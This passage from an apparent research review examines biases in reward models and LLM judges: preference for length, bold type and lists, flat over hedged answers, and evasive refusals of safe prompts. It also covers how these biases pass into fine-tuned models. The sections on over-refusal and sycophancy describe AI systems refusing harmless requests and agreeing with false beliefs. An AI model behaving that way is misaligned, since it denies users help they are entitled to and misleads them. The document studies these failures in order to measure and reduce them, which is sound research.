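DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. Its accuracy on verbose answers is the highest in the column, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from length. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct answers when these were concise, but gave them lower scores when they were made longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the penalty to overcorrection. The experiment did not vary the training data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

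The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The verbose answers went through one more rewrite than the others, and a small model did the rewriting, so errors or awkward wording may account for part of the drop. A double rewrite would have helped separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of verbosity.

Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B gave padded answers lower scores here, although their scores had correlated positively with length on a general benchmark. These results are compatible because longer answers to general prompts may contain more of what the models reward. Filtering with the same reward model could favour longer revisions in one dataset and shorter ones in another, depending on the prompts and on what the reviser adds.

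In these models, length and score were only weakly correlated among candidates for the same prompt. With 64 candidates per prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, *One Bias After Another* found an average absolute correlation of 0.10. With that correlation, the bell-curve formula gives a shift of about 11 tokens, up or down, at N = 16 in the earlier worked example, instead of 42.

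The direction of the bias is also uncertain when the filter is an LLM judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A similar score measures the preference for markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, over plain prose with the same content.

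| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as large as 0.14. Claude's preference for shorter answers could therefore be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too wide to be chance. Claude's row also shows that a judge can strongly prefer formatting without preferring length.

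A larger audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It examined 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, and found almost no verbosity bias in any of them. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict stayed below 0.011. It was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both had clearly favoured padding in Soumik's pairs.

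The results probably differ because of the pairs used. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers from a benchmark, where the longer answer in a pair may also be better or worse. If longer answers are better on average, a correlation near zero could hide a penalty for length. Their result suggests that length did not drive verdicts on those answers, but it doesn't show how the same judge would treat padded revisions.

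A scorer's age and general accuracy don't show whether it favors longer or shorter text. Developers have to measure this bias in the scorer they plan to use, on the kind of prompts and revisions it will filter.

### Lists, bold type and paragraphs

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because a tester can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected 200 responses with each of several formats and compared each response with a copy that had only that format removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. FsfairX, an open reward model popular at the time, chose bold type in 95.5% and lists in 68.5%. Another reward model, ArmoRM, chose bold type in 98% of pairs but was neutral on lists, so different kinds of formatting can need separate tests.

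More recent tests found that reward models often choose an incorrect response when it has more formatting than the correct one. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and varies their formatting. Average accuracy was 74% when both responses had the same formatting, 88% when the correct one had more and 46% when the incorrect one had more. The reward model from the Tulu 3 project fell from 91.9% to 33.9%, so it chose the more heavily formatted wrong answer about two times in three.

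Paragraph breaks appear to matter too, although the evidence is less controlled. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split a benchmark by whether the better response had more or fewer paragraphs than the worse one. FsfairX was right 93.2% of the time when the better response had more paragraphs and 75.6% when it had fewer. GRM, a smaller reward model, had a gap of two points. The two groups contain different questions, so part of FsfairX's gap may come from differences in difficulty.

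Shinoda and colleagues also ran a selection step close to best-of-N. They took five answers from a language model for each of about 60,000 prompts and used a reward model to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The table gives the share of pairs in which the top answer had more of a trait than the bottom one, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Longer | More paragraphs | More bold type |
|---|---|---|---|
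| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 54.9% | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 63.2% | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 50.8% | 55.4% | 66.8% |

INF-ORM was nearly neutral on length, but its highest-scored answer had more bold type than its lowest-scored answer twice as often as it had less. A developer who checked only token counts would have concluded that this filter did not affect style. The figures do not separate bias from quality, since answers with more bold type may also have been better. Comparing the highest-scored answer with the lowest also exaggerates the difference between the kept set and the whole pool.

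### How preference data creates the bias

Reward models learn from comparisons in which the winning response is often longer and more heavily formatted. Zhang and colleagues analysed nearly 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The winning responses averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a set of comparisons that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239.

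Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the controlled pairs, the correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

The jargon figures are more surprising because the training data favored technical answers by only a slight majority, yet the gap between reward models and readers was large. One explanation is that technical answers in ordinary data are often better for other reasons, and the reward model learned to reward the vocabulary as well. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on balanced data at this point in the study, so the analysis shows only that the imbalance and the bias occur together.

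Zhang and colleagues tested the cause directly by adding a bias to clean data. They started with 71,600 comparisons, removed every example that contained the format they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. They trained other models on the same filtered data plus a few pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it.

| Extra pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of lists | Win rate of bold type |
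|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 500 pairs (0.70%) raised the win rate of lists from 51% to 77.5%, and most of that increase had already occurred with about 100 pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs together, and the resulting reward model chose bold type in 89.0% of tests and lists in 92.5%.

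The weighted-sum model from earlier explains why so few examples are enough. The two responses in an ordinary comparison differ in hundreds of ways, so the change is spread across many weights. An injected pair differs only in the list, so only the weight for lists can change. The clean data had no lists left, so no other comparison lowered that weight.

Natural preference data is less extreme, because responses with lists also differ from the alternatives in other ways and sometimes lose. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but it doesn't measure how much bias a given imbalance will produce in practice. In the first row of results, the reward model slightly favoured bold type even when no training example contained any. That preference may have come from the model it was trained from, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which uses bold type heavily in its own answers.

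### When longer or more structured answers are better

These tests all need a way to decide how much preference for a trait is justified. A longer answer may include a warning that the shorter one left out, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is installing software. A reward model that ignored length and structure entirely would miss these differences.

Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, the models' failure rate more than doubled. Annotators may also have a length bias, but many of those longer responses were probably better.

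Zhang and colleagues treat a scorer as unbiased if it gives a 50% win rate, which assumes that formatting adds nothing for the reader. That assumption is reasonable for exclamation marks but harder to accept for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead compare reward models with human choices on the same pairs, and by that standard their models had almost no bias towards structure.

In Soumik's human comparison, by contrast, two annotators chose markdown over plain prose in 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The other study showed people answers that GPT-4o had been asked to make more structured, whereas Soumik's compared markdown with prose. Thirty pairs and two annotators are also too few to establish what readers want. So far, the evidence that scorers favour formatting is much stronger than the evidence on how much more they favour it than people do.

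The maths test in *One Bias After Another* sets a more modest standard, requiring only that extra words not change whether a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. A verbose solution can still score differently from a concise one. This avoids arguments about which style is better, but the test works only where someone can check the answer, which excludes most of the open-ended responses that filtered revisions are meant to improve.

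The choice of test cases can also favour overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark drawn from human votes in which the longer or more heavily formatted response lost. These cases reveal a scorer that favours length or formatting, but a scorer that always chose the shorter, plainer response would do very well on them. RM-Bench guards against this by also including pairs in which the better-formatted response is correct.

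Soumik applied the same idea to length. Besides the padded expansions, the judges compared 25 complete answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. Three of them, Llama and the two Gemini models, had also favoured padding. For those three, penalising every long answer would remove some of the padding, but also useful content that they had correctly preferred.

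## Controlled tests of reward models: confident tone and evasive refusal

A model should admit when it is unsure of an answer, and it should decline to help someone hack into a neighbour's wifi. So a reward model that prefers confident answers to hedged ones is biased only when doubt is warranted, and one that prefers refusals is biased only when a safe answer is possible. Testers have to vary the correctness of the answer as well as its tone, and the safety of the request as well as whether the response refuses it.

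Almost all of this evidence comes from tests of scorers on ready-made answers. The exception is a set of scores for revisions from the Constitutional AI experiments.

### Hedged and flat answers

In the hedging test from *One Bias After Another*, each counterfactual pair contains the same answer to the same question. The flat version begins "The answer is", and the hedged version begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Crossing this with right and wrong answers gives four responses, which an ideal reward model would rank as follows:

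$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

Confidence makes a right answer more useful and a wrong answer more misleading. The test covered about 27,000 questions from four multiple-choice sets. The first two columns of figures below are for the largest set, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column is an average over all four sets.

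| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer to the flat wrong one | Prefers the hedged right answer to the flat wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |

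All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer hedged, which reverses the last step of the ideal ranking. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the grade-school maths questions, every model chose a flat wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already close to guessing on the maths questions, so it had little to lose.

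The extra length of the hedged answers explains little of this. The three Skywork models lost between 23 and 31 points when the hedge added seven words. In the earlier padding test, the same models lost between 7 and 14 points when about 300 words were added, although the mix of questions was different.

The weighted-sum model of a reward model shows why the ideal ranking is hard to learn. Suppose a right answer adds $c$ points and a hedge subtracts $h$ points whether or not the answer is right. Ranking flat right answers above hedged right ones requires $h$ to be zero or positive, while ranking hedged wrong answers above flat wrong ones requires it to be zero or negative. Both requirements hold only if $h$ is zero, so that hedges don't affect the score. If $h$ exceeds $c$, hedged right answers score below flat wrong ones. To reward doubt where it is warranted, a reward model has to score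 a hedge differently depending on whether the answer is right.

In most of the models, the preference for unhedged answers hardly depended on whether the model could identify the right answer. On MMLU questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it could not. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions for which the testers used the most plausible wrong options. It preferred the unhedged version of the right answer 84.6% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 23.5% of the time when it could not. It also preferred hedged wrong answers to unhedged wrong ones in 62.6% of cases. The same model strongly favoured unhedged answers on maths, so its treatment of hedging varies with the questions.

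The bias against hedging does not seem to help these models much in other respects. *One Bias After Another* removed the direction in each model's internal representation that best separates hedged from flat answers. The accuracy loss from hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

The test used one stock phrase at the start of a very short answer. A revision of the wifi answer would more likely hedge a particular claim, by writing that hacking "may" bring legal trouble, and a reward model could score that differently. Hedging also differs from vagueness, which some reward models over-reward, because an answer can be vague without admitting any doubt.

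### Confidence scores at the end of an answer

In an earlier test, described in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why models trained by reinforcement learning tend to state high confidence. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a benchmark, added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each response without changing its wording. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

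When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the response was a preferred or a rejected one. When the rejected response had the high score and the preferred response had the low one, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they had without scores.

Ordinary preference data seldom contains explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the reward models probably did not learn this preference from similar examples. They may have learned to prefer confident wording and extended that preference to scores, but the experiment does not test that explanation. Not all of the benchmark's rejected responses are wrong. Some may be correct but less helpful, and for those a high confidence score could be accurate.

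*One Bias After Another* applied the same idea to more recent reward models. It used the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of a numerical scale because some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, the researchers recorded which label raised the right answer's score most and whether the reward model had identified that answer. If a model rewarded confidence only where it could identify the right answer, the label and the identification would be strongly correlated.

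The correlations were 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and about zero for DeBERTa. The best of these models therefore give some weight to whether confidence is justified, but not much. These figures do not directly replicate the 2024 result, because a correlation does not show how often the "high" label won.

Part of the preference for confidence was useful in the two Llama-based models. Fully removing the direction associated with confidence labels lowered their correlations to 0.13 and 0.10. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same change raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, which suggests that its preference for confidence was mostly indiscriminate.

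A reward model can learn to treat confidence differently in good and bad responses if it is trained on comparisons that vary the confidence of each. Leng and colleagues turned each preference pair into four responses by adding a high and a low confidence score to both the preferred and the rejected response. They then trained an existing reward model to rate the preferred response higher when its confidence was high, and the rejected response higher when its confidence was low. Afterwards, the model favoured low confidence on rejected responses, and its choices between responses without confidence scores did not change significantly. But the method treats preferred responses as right and rejected ones as wrong, so the model also learns from any mistakes in the preference labels.

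### Worked example: two revisions of a wrong answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the reviser wrongly believes that it is Sydney. It writes two revisions:

- The answer is Sydney.
- I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney.

The second, hedged revision is better because it gives the user a reason to check. If Skywork-Qwen-8B behaves on this question as it did on MMLU, a best-of-2 filter will keep the first revision about 94% of the time. With the AllenAI model, at its PlausibleQA rate, the filter would keep the hedged revision 63% of the time.

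The improvement rule has the same problem. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, a revision that adds doubt to a flat answer has a 6% chance of passing, while one that removes doubt from a hedged answer has a 94% chance. A developer could instruct the reviser to acknowledge uncertainty and then discard nearly all the revisions of wrong answers that do so.

Suppose that across many such questions, all the revisions are wrong and half are hedged. By the earlier best-of-2 formula, the hedged share falls from 50% in the pool to 28% in the kept set.

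The reviser might instead correct "The answer is Sydney" to "I think the answer is Canberra." On MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored a hedged correct answer higher than a flat wrong one 55.6% of the time. At that rate, the filter would keep the wrong answer in about 44% of such cases.

Some loss of hedging is harmless. If a reviser hedges mostly when it is wrong, a filter that scored only correctness would also remove hedged answers. Penalising hedges could help such a filter choose an unhedged right answer over a hedged wrong one. The bias against hedging does harm when every revision is wrong, or when the right one is hedged. These cases are likely to involve harder questions, where a model most needs examples of how to express doubt.

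### How harmlessness comparisons reward refusal

The evidence is weaker for refusal than for confidence. A tester can add seven words expressing doubt and leave the rest of an answer unchanged, but a refusal replaces the answer, so the two versions also differ in content, length and usually format. The reward-model results on safe requests date from 2024, and a more recent analysis examines a benchmark's labels without testing a reward model. However, there is a good explanation of how a preference for refusals can arise.

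*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, describes how the company collected its comparisons. For helpfulness, workers chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful response, so the other response became the preferred one.

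When two responses to a prompt written to provoke harm are compared, a bare "I can't answer that" tends to win because it contains nothing harmful, while a longer response that explains the objection might include a risky detail or a clumsy remark. Training on these comparisons makes the reward model score refusals higher. Comparisons in which an unnecessary refusal loses would lower those scores again, but prompts written to provoke harm produce few of them. Ordinary helpfulness prompts may not produce many either, because neither response is likely to refuse.

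Bai and colleagues gave much the same account of their own assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of a conversation. They traced this to workers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They wrote that asking simply for the more harmless response had probably produced a lot of data that favoured evasion, and that asking for the more harmful response at each step may also have contributed.

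Bai and colleagues changed the instructions for the comparison tests in *Constitutional AI*. When two responses were similarly harmless, workers were now to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent one to the more evasive one. The gap between the models' harmlessness ratings was much smaller than in the earlier work. A model trained with human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness also did worse late in training, and the researchers suspected that it was becoming more evasive. They had also changed the company that supplied the workers, so the new instructions may not fully explain why the gap shrank.

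The new instructions applied only to these tests. The human comparisons used to train the preference models were collected earlier, and Bai and colleagues thought this data had probably trained the models to reward evasion. A developer who filtered data with one of those models would still be applying the old instructions.

To train the new assistant, the researchers replaced the human harmlessness labels with choices made by a language model guided by written principles. The assistant was almost never evasive. The new labels may not be the only reason, because its training started from a model fine-tuned on revisions that were themselves rarely evasive. With too much training, some versions began telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

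In the same paper, Bai and colleagues scored four successive revisions with three preference models trained on human comparisons: one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness, and one for both. Average scores rose with each revision under the harmlessness and combined models but fell under the helpfulness model. Under the improvement rule, the harmlessness model would tend to pass the revised wifi answer, while the helpfulness model would tend to favour the original. Since few of the revisions were evasive, these results do not show how highly any of the three models would score an evasive one.

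### Safe requests that look unsafe

Researchers test for excessive refusal with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (2023) is a collection of such prompts, with unsafe ones for contrast. Meta's chat model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, while one Mistral model refused almost none. A chat model's refusal rate does not determine which of its answers a reward model would select.

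*RewardBench* (2024) used the prompts to test scorers by pairing a refusal with a response that complies. The scorer should prefer the refusal on unsafe prompts and the answer on safe ones. The last column of the table applies the earlier best-of-2 formula to a pool of safe-prompt revisions that is 20% refusals, assuming that refusals beat answers as often as they did in the test.

| Scorer | Prefers the refusal, unsafe prompts | Prefers the answer, safe prompts | Refusals kept from the 20% pool |
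|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 6.0% |
| ArmoRM | 100.0% | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2% | 94.8% | 5.7% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 91.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% | 22.7% |

Only Qwen preferred refusals to answers on safe prompts, and it chose them 58% of the time, well below the 70% in the earlier worked example. StableLM chose the answer only slightly more often than chance. Starling and ArmoRM did well on both safe and dangerous prompts, so a reward model can score refusals of dangerous requests highly without favouring refusals on safe ones.

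UltraRM almost always scored answers above refusals, but it also scored compliance above refusal for many requests that should have been refused. On a separate set of dangerous requests, it scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time. As a filter, it would remove evasive refusals and many necessary ones.

*RewardBench* selected these scorers to illustrate different patterns, so they do not show how common each pattern is. None of them is current, and Qwen and StableLM are chat models used as scorers. The two responses in each pair also differ in more than whether they refuse. For example, a scorer with a length bias could prefer the answer to a safe prompt because it is longer.

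An overall safety score can hide this problem. Qwen chose the refusal for most of the safe prompts but still scored 76.3% overall, because four of the five groups of prompts behind that score reward refusing. A developer who wants to detect a preference for evasive refusal has to look at the results for safe prompts separately.

Changing the training data can shift these scores considerably. Two versions of Zephyr, another chat model, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, but scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety. *RewardBench* attributes the gap to the removal of refusals from the data. This fits the explanation from harmlessness comparisons, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the published scores do not report safe prompts separately.

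### Apologies and correct refusals

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched automatically for surface patterns that predict which response a dataset labels as better. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, the strongest pattern had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the odds of a response being preferred were 161 times as high when the pattern was present as when it was absent.

The paper's main text describes this pattern as apologetic refusal, but the full results define it more narrowly, as a prompt about personal information combined with a refusal phrase in the response. Every matching response in the validation data was the preferred one, which would normally make the odds ratio infinite. The reported figure of 161 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment, and its exact size means little.

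Apologetic words alone, such as "sorry", had an odds ratio of 25.5. Responses that contained them were preferred 89% of the time, which, given the odds ratio, implies that about 24% of responses without an apology were preferred. Words such as "cannot" and "unable" had an odds ratio of 10.2.

Much of this probably reflects correct labelling. When a prompt asks for someone's private information, the better response is often a refusal, and refusals usually contain words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Responses with many numbers or line breaks were more likely to be rejected, perhaps because harmful instructions tend to contain them.

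Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar result in film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predicted whether a review was positive, but removing such patterns had almost no effect on a trained classifier's predictions. None of the 13 patterns they could test met their criterion for a causal effect. They explain that sentiment words predict the label because they express what the label measures. Refusal phrases relate to a "should refuse" label in much the same way.

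The causal test did not cover the safety data, so the odds ratios do not show that any reward model relies on apologies. The figures do show a weakness in the benchmark. A reward model that simply rewarded the word "sorry" would score well on many of these examples, even if it also favoured apologetic refusals of safe requests. Comparing the same refusal with and without an apology would test the effect of the wording, and adding safe prompts would test whether the model favours refusing when it should not.

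### Language-model judges and human users

There is some direct evidence that LLM judges, when used as the filter, rate refusals more favourably than people do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) separated refusals on ethical grounds, such as possible harm, from refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. LLM judges rated the ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, so a general leniency towards unanswered questions does not explain the result.

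The human ratings are an imperfect standard here, because a user whose request was refused may rate the response poorly even if the refusal was right. A judge that considers harm to other people could reasonably disagree with that rating. The gap is evidence of a bias towards evasive refusal only if the requests were safe to answer.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most of the models it examined justified their refusals on ethical grounds, so a preference for ethical explanations could affect many refusals. These explanations blame the user's request. If a filter over-rewards them, the next model could learn to refuse more often and to lecture users more often.

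*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews earlier user studies and reports that users generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to plain denials. The revised wifi answer explains the privacy and legal problems, so it is closer to what they prefer than "I can't help with that". A useful filter would have to distinguish between these kinds of refusal and recognise when a refusal is unnecessary.

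Written rules can make the desired behaviour explicit. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives LLM judges separate instructions for unsafe and safe prompts. For unsafe prompts, the judge looks for a clear refusal with a brief reason and no harmful detail. For safe prompts, it looks for a direct, accurate answer and penalises unnecessary refusal. Rule-based rewards are similar but used in reinforcement learning, where they score responses against written rules about how a model should refuse or comply.

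These instructions work only if the prompt's type is known. A benchmark provides it, but a real pipeline has to infer it. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of excessive refusal, found that LLM judges could label a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal as toxic because it contained the word "illegal". A filter that made this mistake would apply the instructions for unsafe prompts and reward a refusal to answer a harmless question.

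*OR-Bench* addressed the problem by having a model without moderation answer the doubtful prompts, then checking whether the answers were harmful. A pipeline that filters revisions could do something similar when every revision is a refusal, since the pool would otherwise contain no example of a safe answer.

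## Fine-tuning experiments: how much of a bias reaches the trained model

A reward model may choose bold type in nine pairs out of ten and still have little effect on the model trained with it, if the revisions hardly differ in formatting or the trained model copies them only in part. Some training methods can instead make a trait much stronger than it is in the selected answers. To measure how much of a bias gets through, researchers have to train a model and examine what it writes.

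### Four measurements

An experiment on amplification needs the average of the trait in four places:

- the pool of revisions before filtering ($P$)
- the kept set ($K$)
- the answers of a model trained on the kept set ($M_K$)
- the answers of a control model trained on a random sample of the pool, equal in size to the kept set ($M_R$)

Both models answer the same new prompts. The selection shift is $K - P$, which the covariance formula predicts. With the random control, the filter's effect on the trained model is $M_K - M_R$. Dividing this by the selection shift gives the share of the shift that reaches the model:

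$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{M_K - M_R}{K - P}.$$

In the earlier length example, 12.5 of the filter's 25 extra tokens reached the model, so the pass-through is 0.5.

A pass-through above 1 means that training enlarged the shift that filtering produced in the data. Comparing $M_K$ with $K$ alone would not show this reliably, because the control can also overshoot its data. Suppose the pool averages 200 tokens, the kept set 225, the filter-trained model 240 and the control 205. The filter-trained model exceeds its data by 15 tokens, but the control exceeds its own by 5, so only 10 tokens of the overshoot come from the filtering. The pass-through is (240 − 205)/(225 − 200) = 35/25, or 1.4.

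The control sample has to match the filter. For best-of-N, it should contain one random revision per prompt. A threshold may reject every revision for some prompts. Developers can then draw the control from the remaining prompts to isolate the effect of selecting revisions, or from the whole pool to also include the effect of the changed mix of prompts.

These effects are small, so the number of answers has to be planned in advance. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 60 tokens, having an 80% chance of detecting a 12.5-token difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 360 answers from each model. In the earlier refusal example, the rate rose from 20% to 26.4%. If half of that rise reached the model, detecting it would require about 2,600 answers from each. Training runs also differ by chance, so a gap between two models should be checked by repeating the training.

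Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot show whether a correction to a reward model removed a bias or moved it to another trait. They therefore recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers that optimisation produces.

### How closely supervised training copies its data

Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed target, the distribution of its examples. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) includes a small comparison of supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Both methods started from Llama3-8B and used grade-school maths data. The lengths below come from 50 test questions.

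| Training | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| Supervised, 1,000 examples | 426 |
| Supervised, 1,000 examples, then DPO, 9,000 examples | 446 |
| DPO only, 10,000 examples | 568 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. Supervised training moved the model's answers 82% of the way from their original length to that figure. DPO alone overshot it by 111 characters, often with rambling multi-step answers, but DPO after a short supervised stage stayed close to the data. These averages are rough because they come from only fifty questions. The comparison also used no filter, so it measures how well each method copies a length, not how much of a shift caused by selection reaches the trained model.

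A model can pick up the style of its training data as well as the length. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that standard supervised training on OpenR1-15K, a set of long worked solutions, reproduced their monologue style at nearly the same length. The model's answers were longer and substantially less accurate than those from the other methods the paper compared.

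How closely a trained model matches its data also depends on when training stops. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a refined version of the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples. After an early stage, the model's answers grew shorter as training continued, while their win rate with an automatic judge kept rising. For a fair comparison, a model trained on filtered revisions and its control therefore need the same number of passes through their data.

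*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) selected training answers by length alone and also trained models on random subsets. Models trained on short answers lost at least 79% of their comparisons. The random subsets provide the control needed to test for amplification, but the outcomes are benchmark scores and the preferences of GPT-4, which may itself favour longer answers. These outcomes do not show how much the length of the models' answers changed.

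### Training on answers that a scorer approved

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied plain supervised training to best-of-n answers. They fine-tuned a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on its own highest-scoring answers to a batch of prompts, then used the updated model to answer the next batch.

The model's average reward rose, so supervised training passed on at least part of what the filter selected. The model also became worse at translating French and at reading comprehension, while its common-sense question answering improved and then declined. These measurements cover only reward and skills, so they do not show which traits earned the higher scores. A control trained on randomly chosen answers would show whether selection caused the losses or whether any further training on those prompts would have caused them.

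Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, came closest to testing filtered revisions. They took 50 questions with high-scoring answers and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add one of 11 biases, such as needless length, emotional tone or an irrelevant citation. GPT-4o also judged the rewrites, scoring each from 1 to 10. Rewrites that scored at least 9 passed, and the rest went back for another rewrite.

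The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the top-scoring biased rewrite for each question. They trained other copies on the original clean answers, and some on a mixture that included 1,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the average scores that the GPT-4o judge and JudgeLM, an open model trained for judging, gave on 92 new questions.

| Training data | GPT-4o judge | JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
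| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased rewrites | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| Alpaca and 50 clean answers | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| Alpaca and 50 biased rewrites | 8.79 | 7.99 |
| Alpaca only | 8.73 | 7.78 |

The GPT-4o judge had approved the biased rewrites, but it scored the model trained on them 0.40 points below the one trained on clean answers. JudgeLM scored the bias-trained model 0.06 points higher, and 0.29 points higher when each model was trained on only 10 examples. On two harder sets of questions, however, both judges rated the clean-trained model higher.

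The biased rewrites made up less than 5% of the mixture, and the gap under the GPT-4o judge almost vanished. A developer who adds a small kept set to a large amount of other data should therefore expect a weaker effect than one who trains on the kept set alone.

These scores do not show whether the model became wordier or more emotional. Gao and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM rewarded stylistic features from the biased data. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring those features in the answers. The clean answers also differ from a random sample of the pool because they never went through the rewriting loop, so the gap between the two models combines the effects of the reviser and the filter.

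The judge's scores also changed between evaluations. Rewrites with an irrelevant or incorrect reference to an authority needed a 9 to pass, but the GPT-4o judge gave such rewrites an average of 3.94 in a later evaluation with a detailed scoring prompt. The change of prompt may explain much of the drop. But any loop that rewrites an answer until it passes will also keep some answers that scored high by chance, so developers should score the kept answers again before trusting them.

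### Warm rewrites and agreement with false beliefs

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides the best evidence from supervised fine-tuning that a change in tone can alter other behaviour. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style and told it to preserve their exact meaning and factual accuracy. They checked a random sample of 50 rewrites, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the warm responses without using a reward model to filter them.

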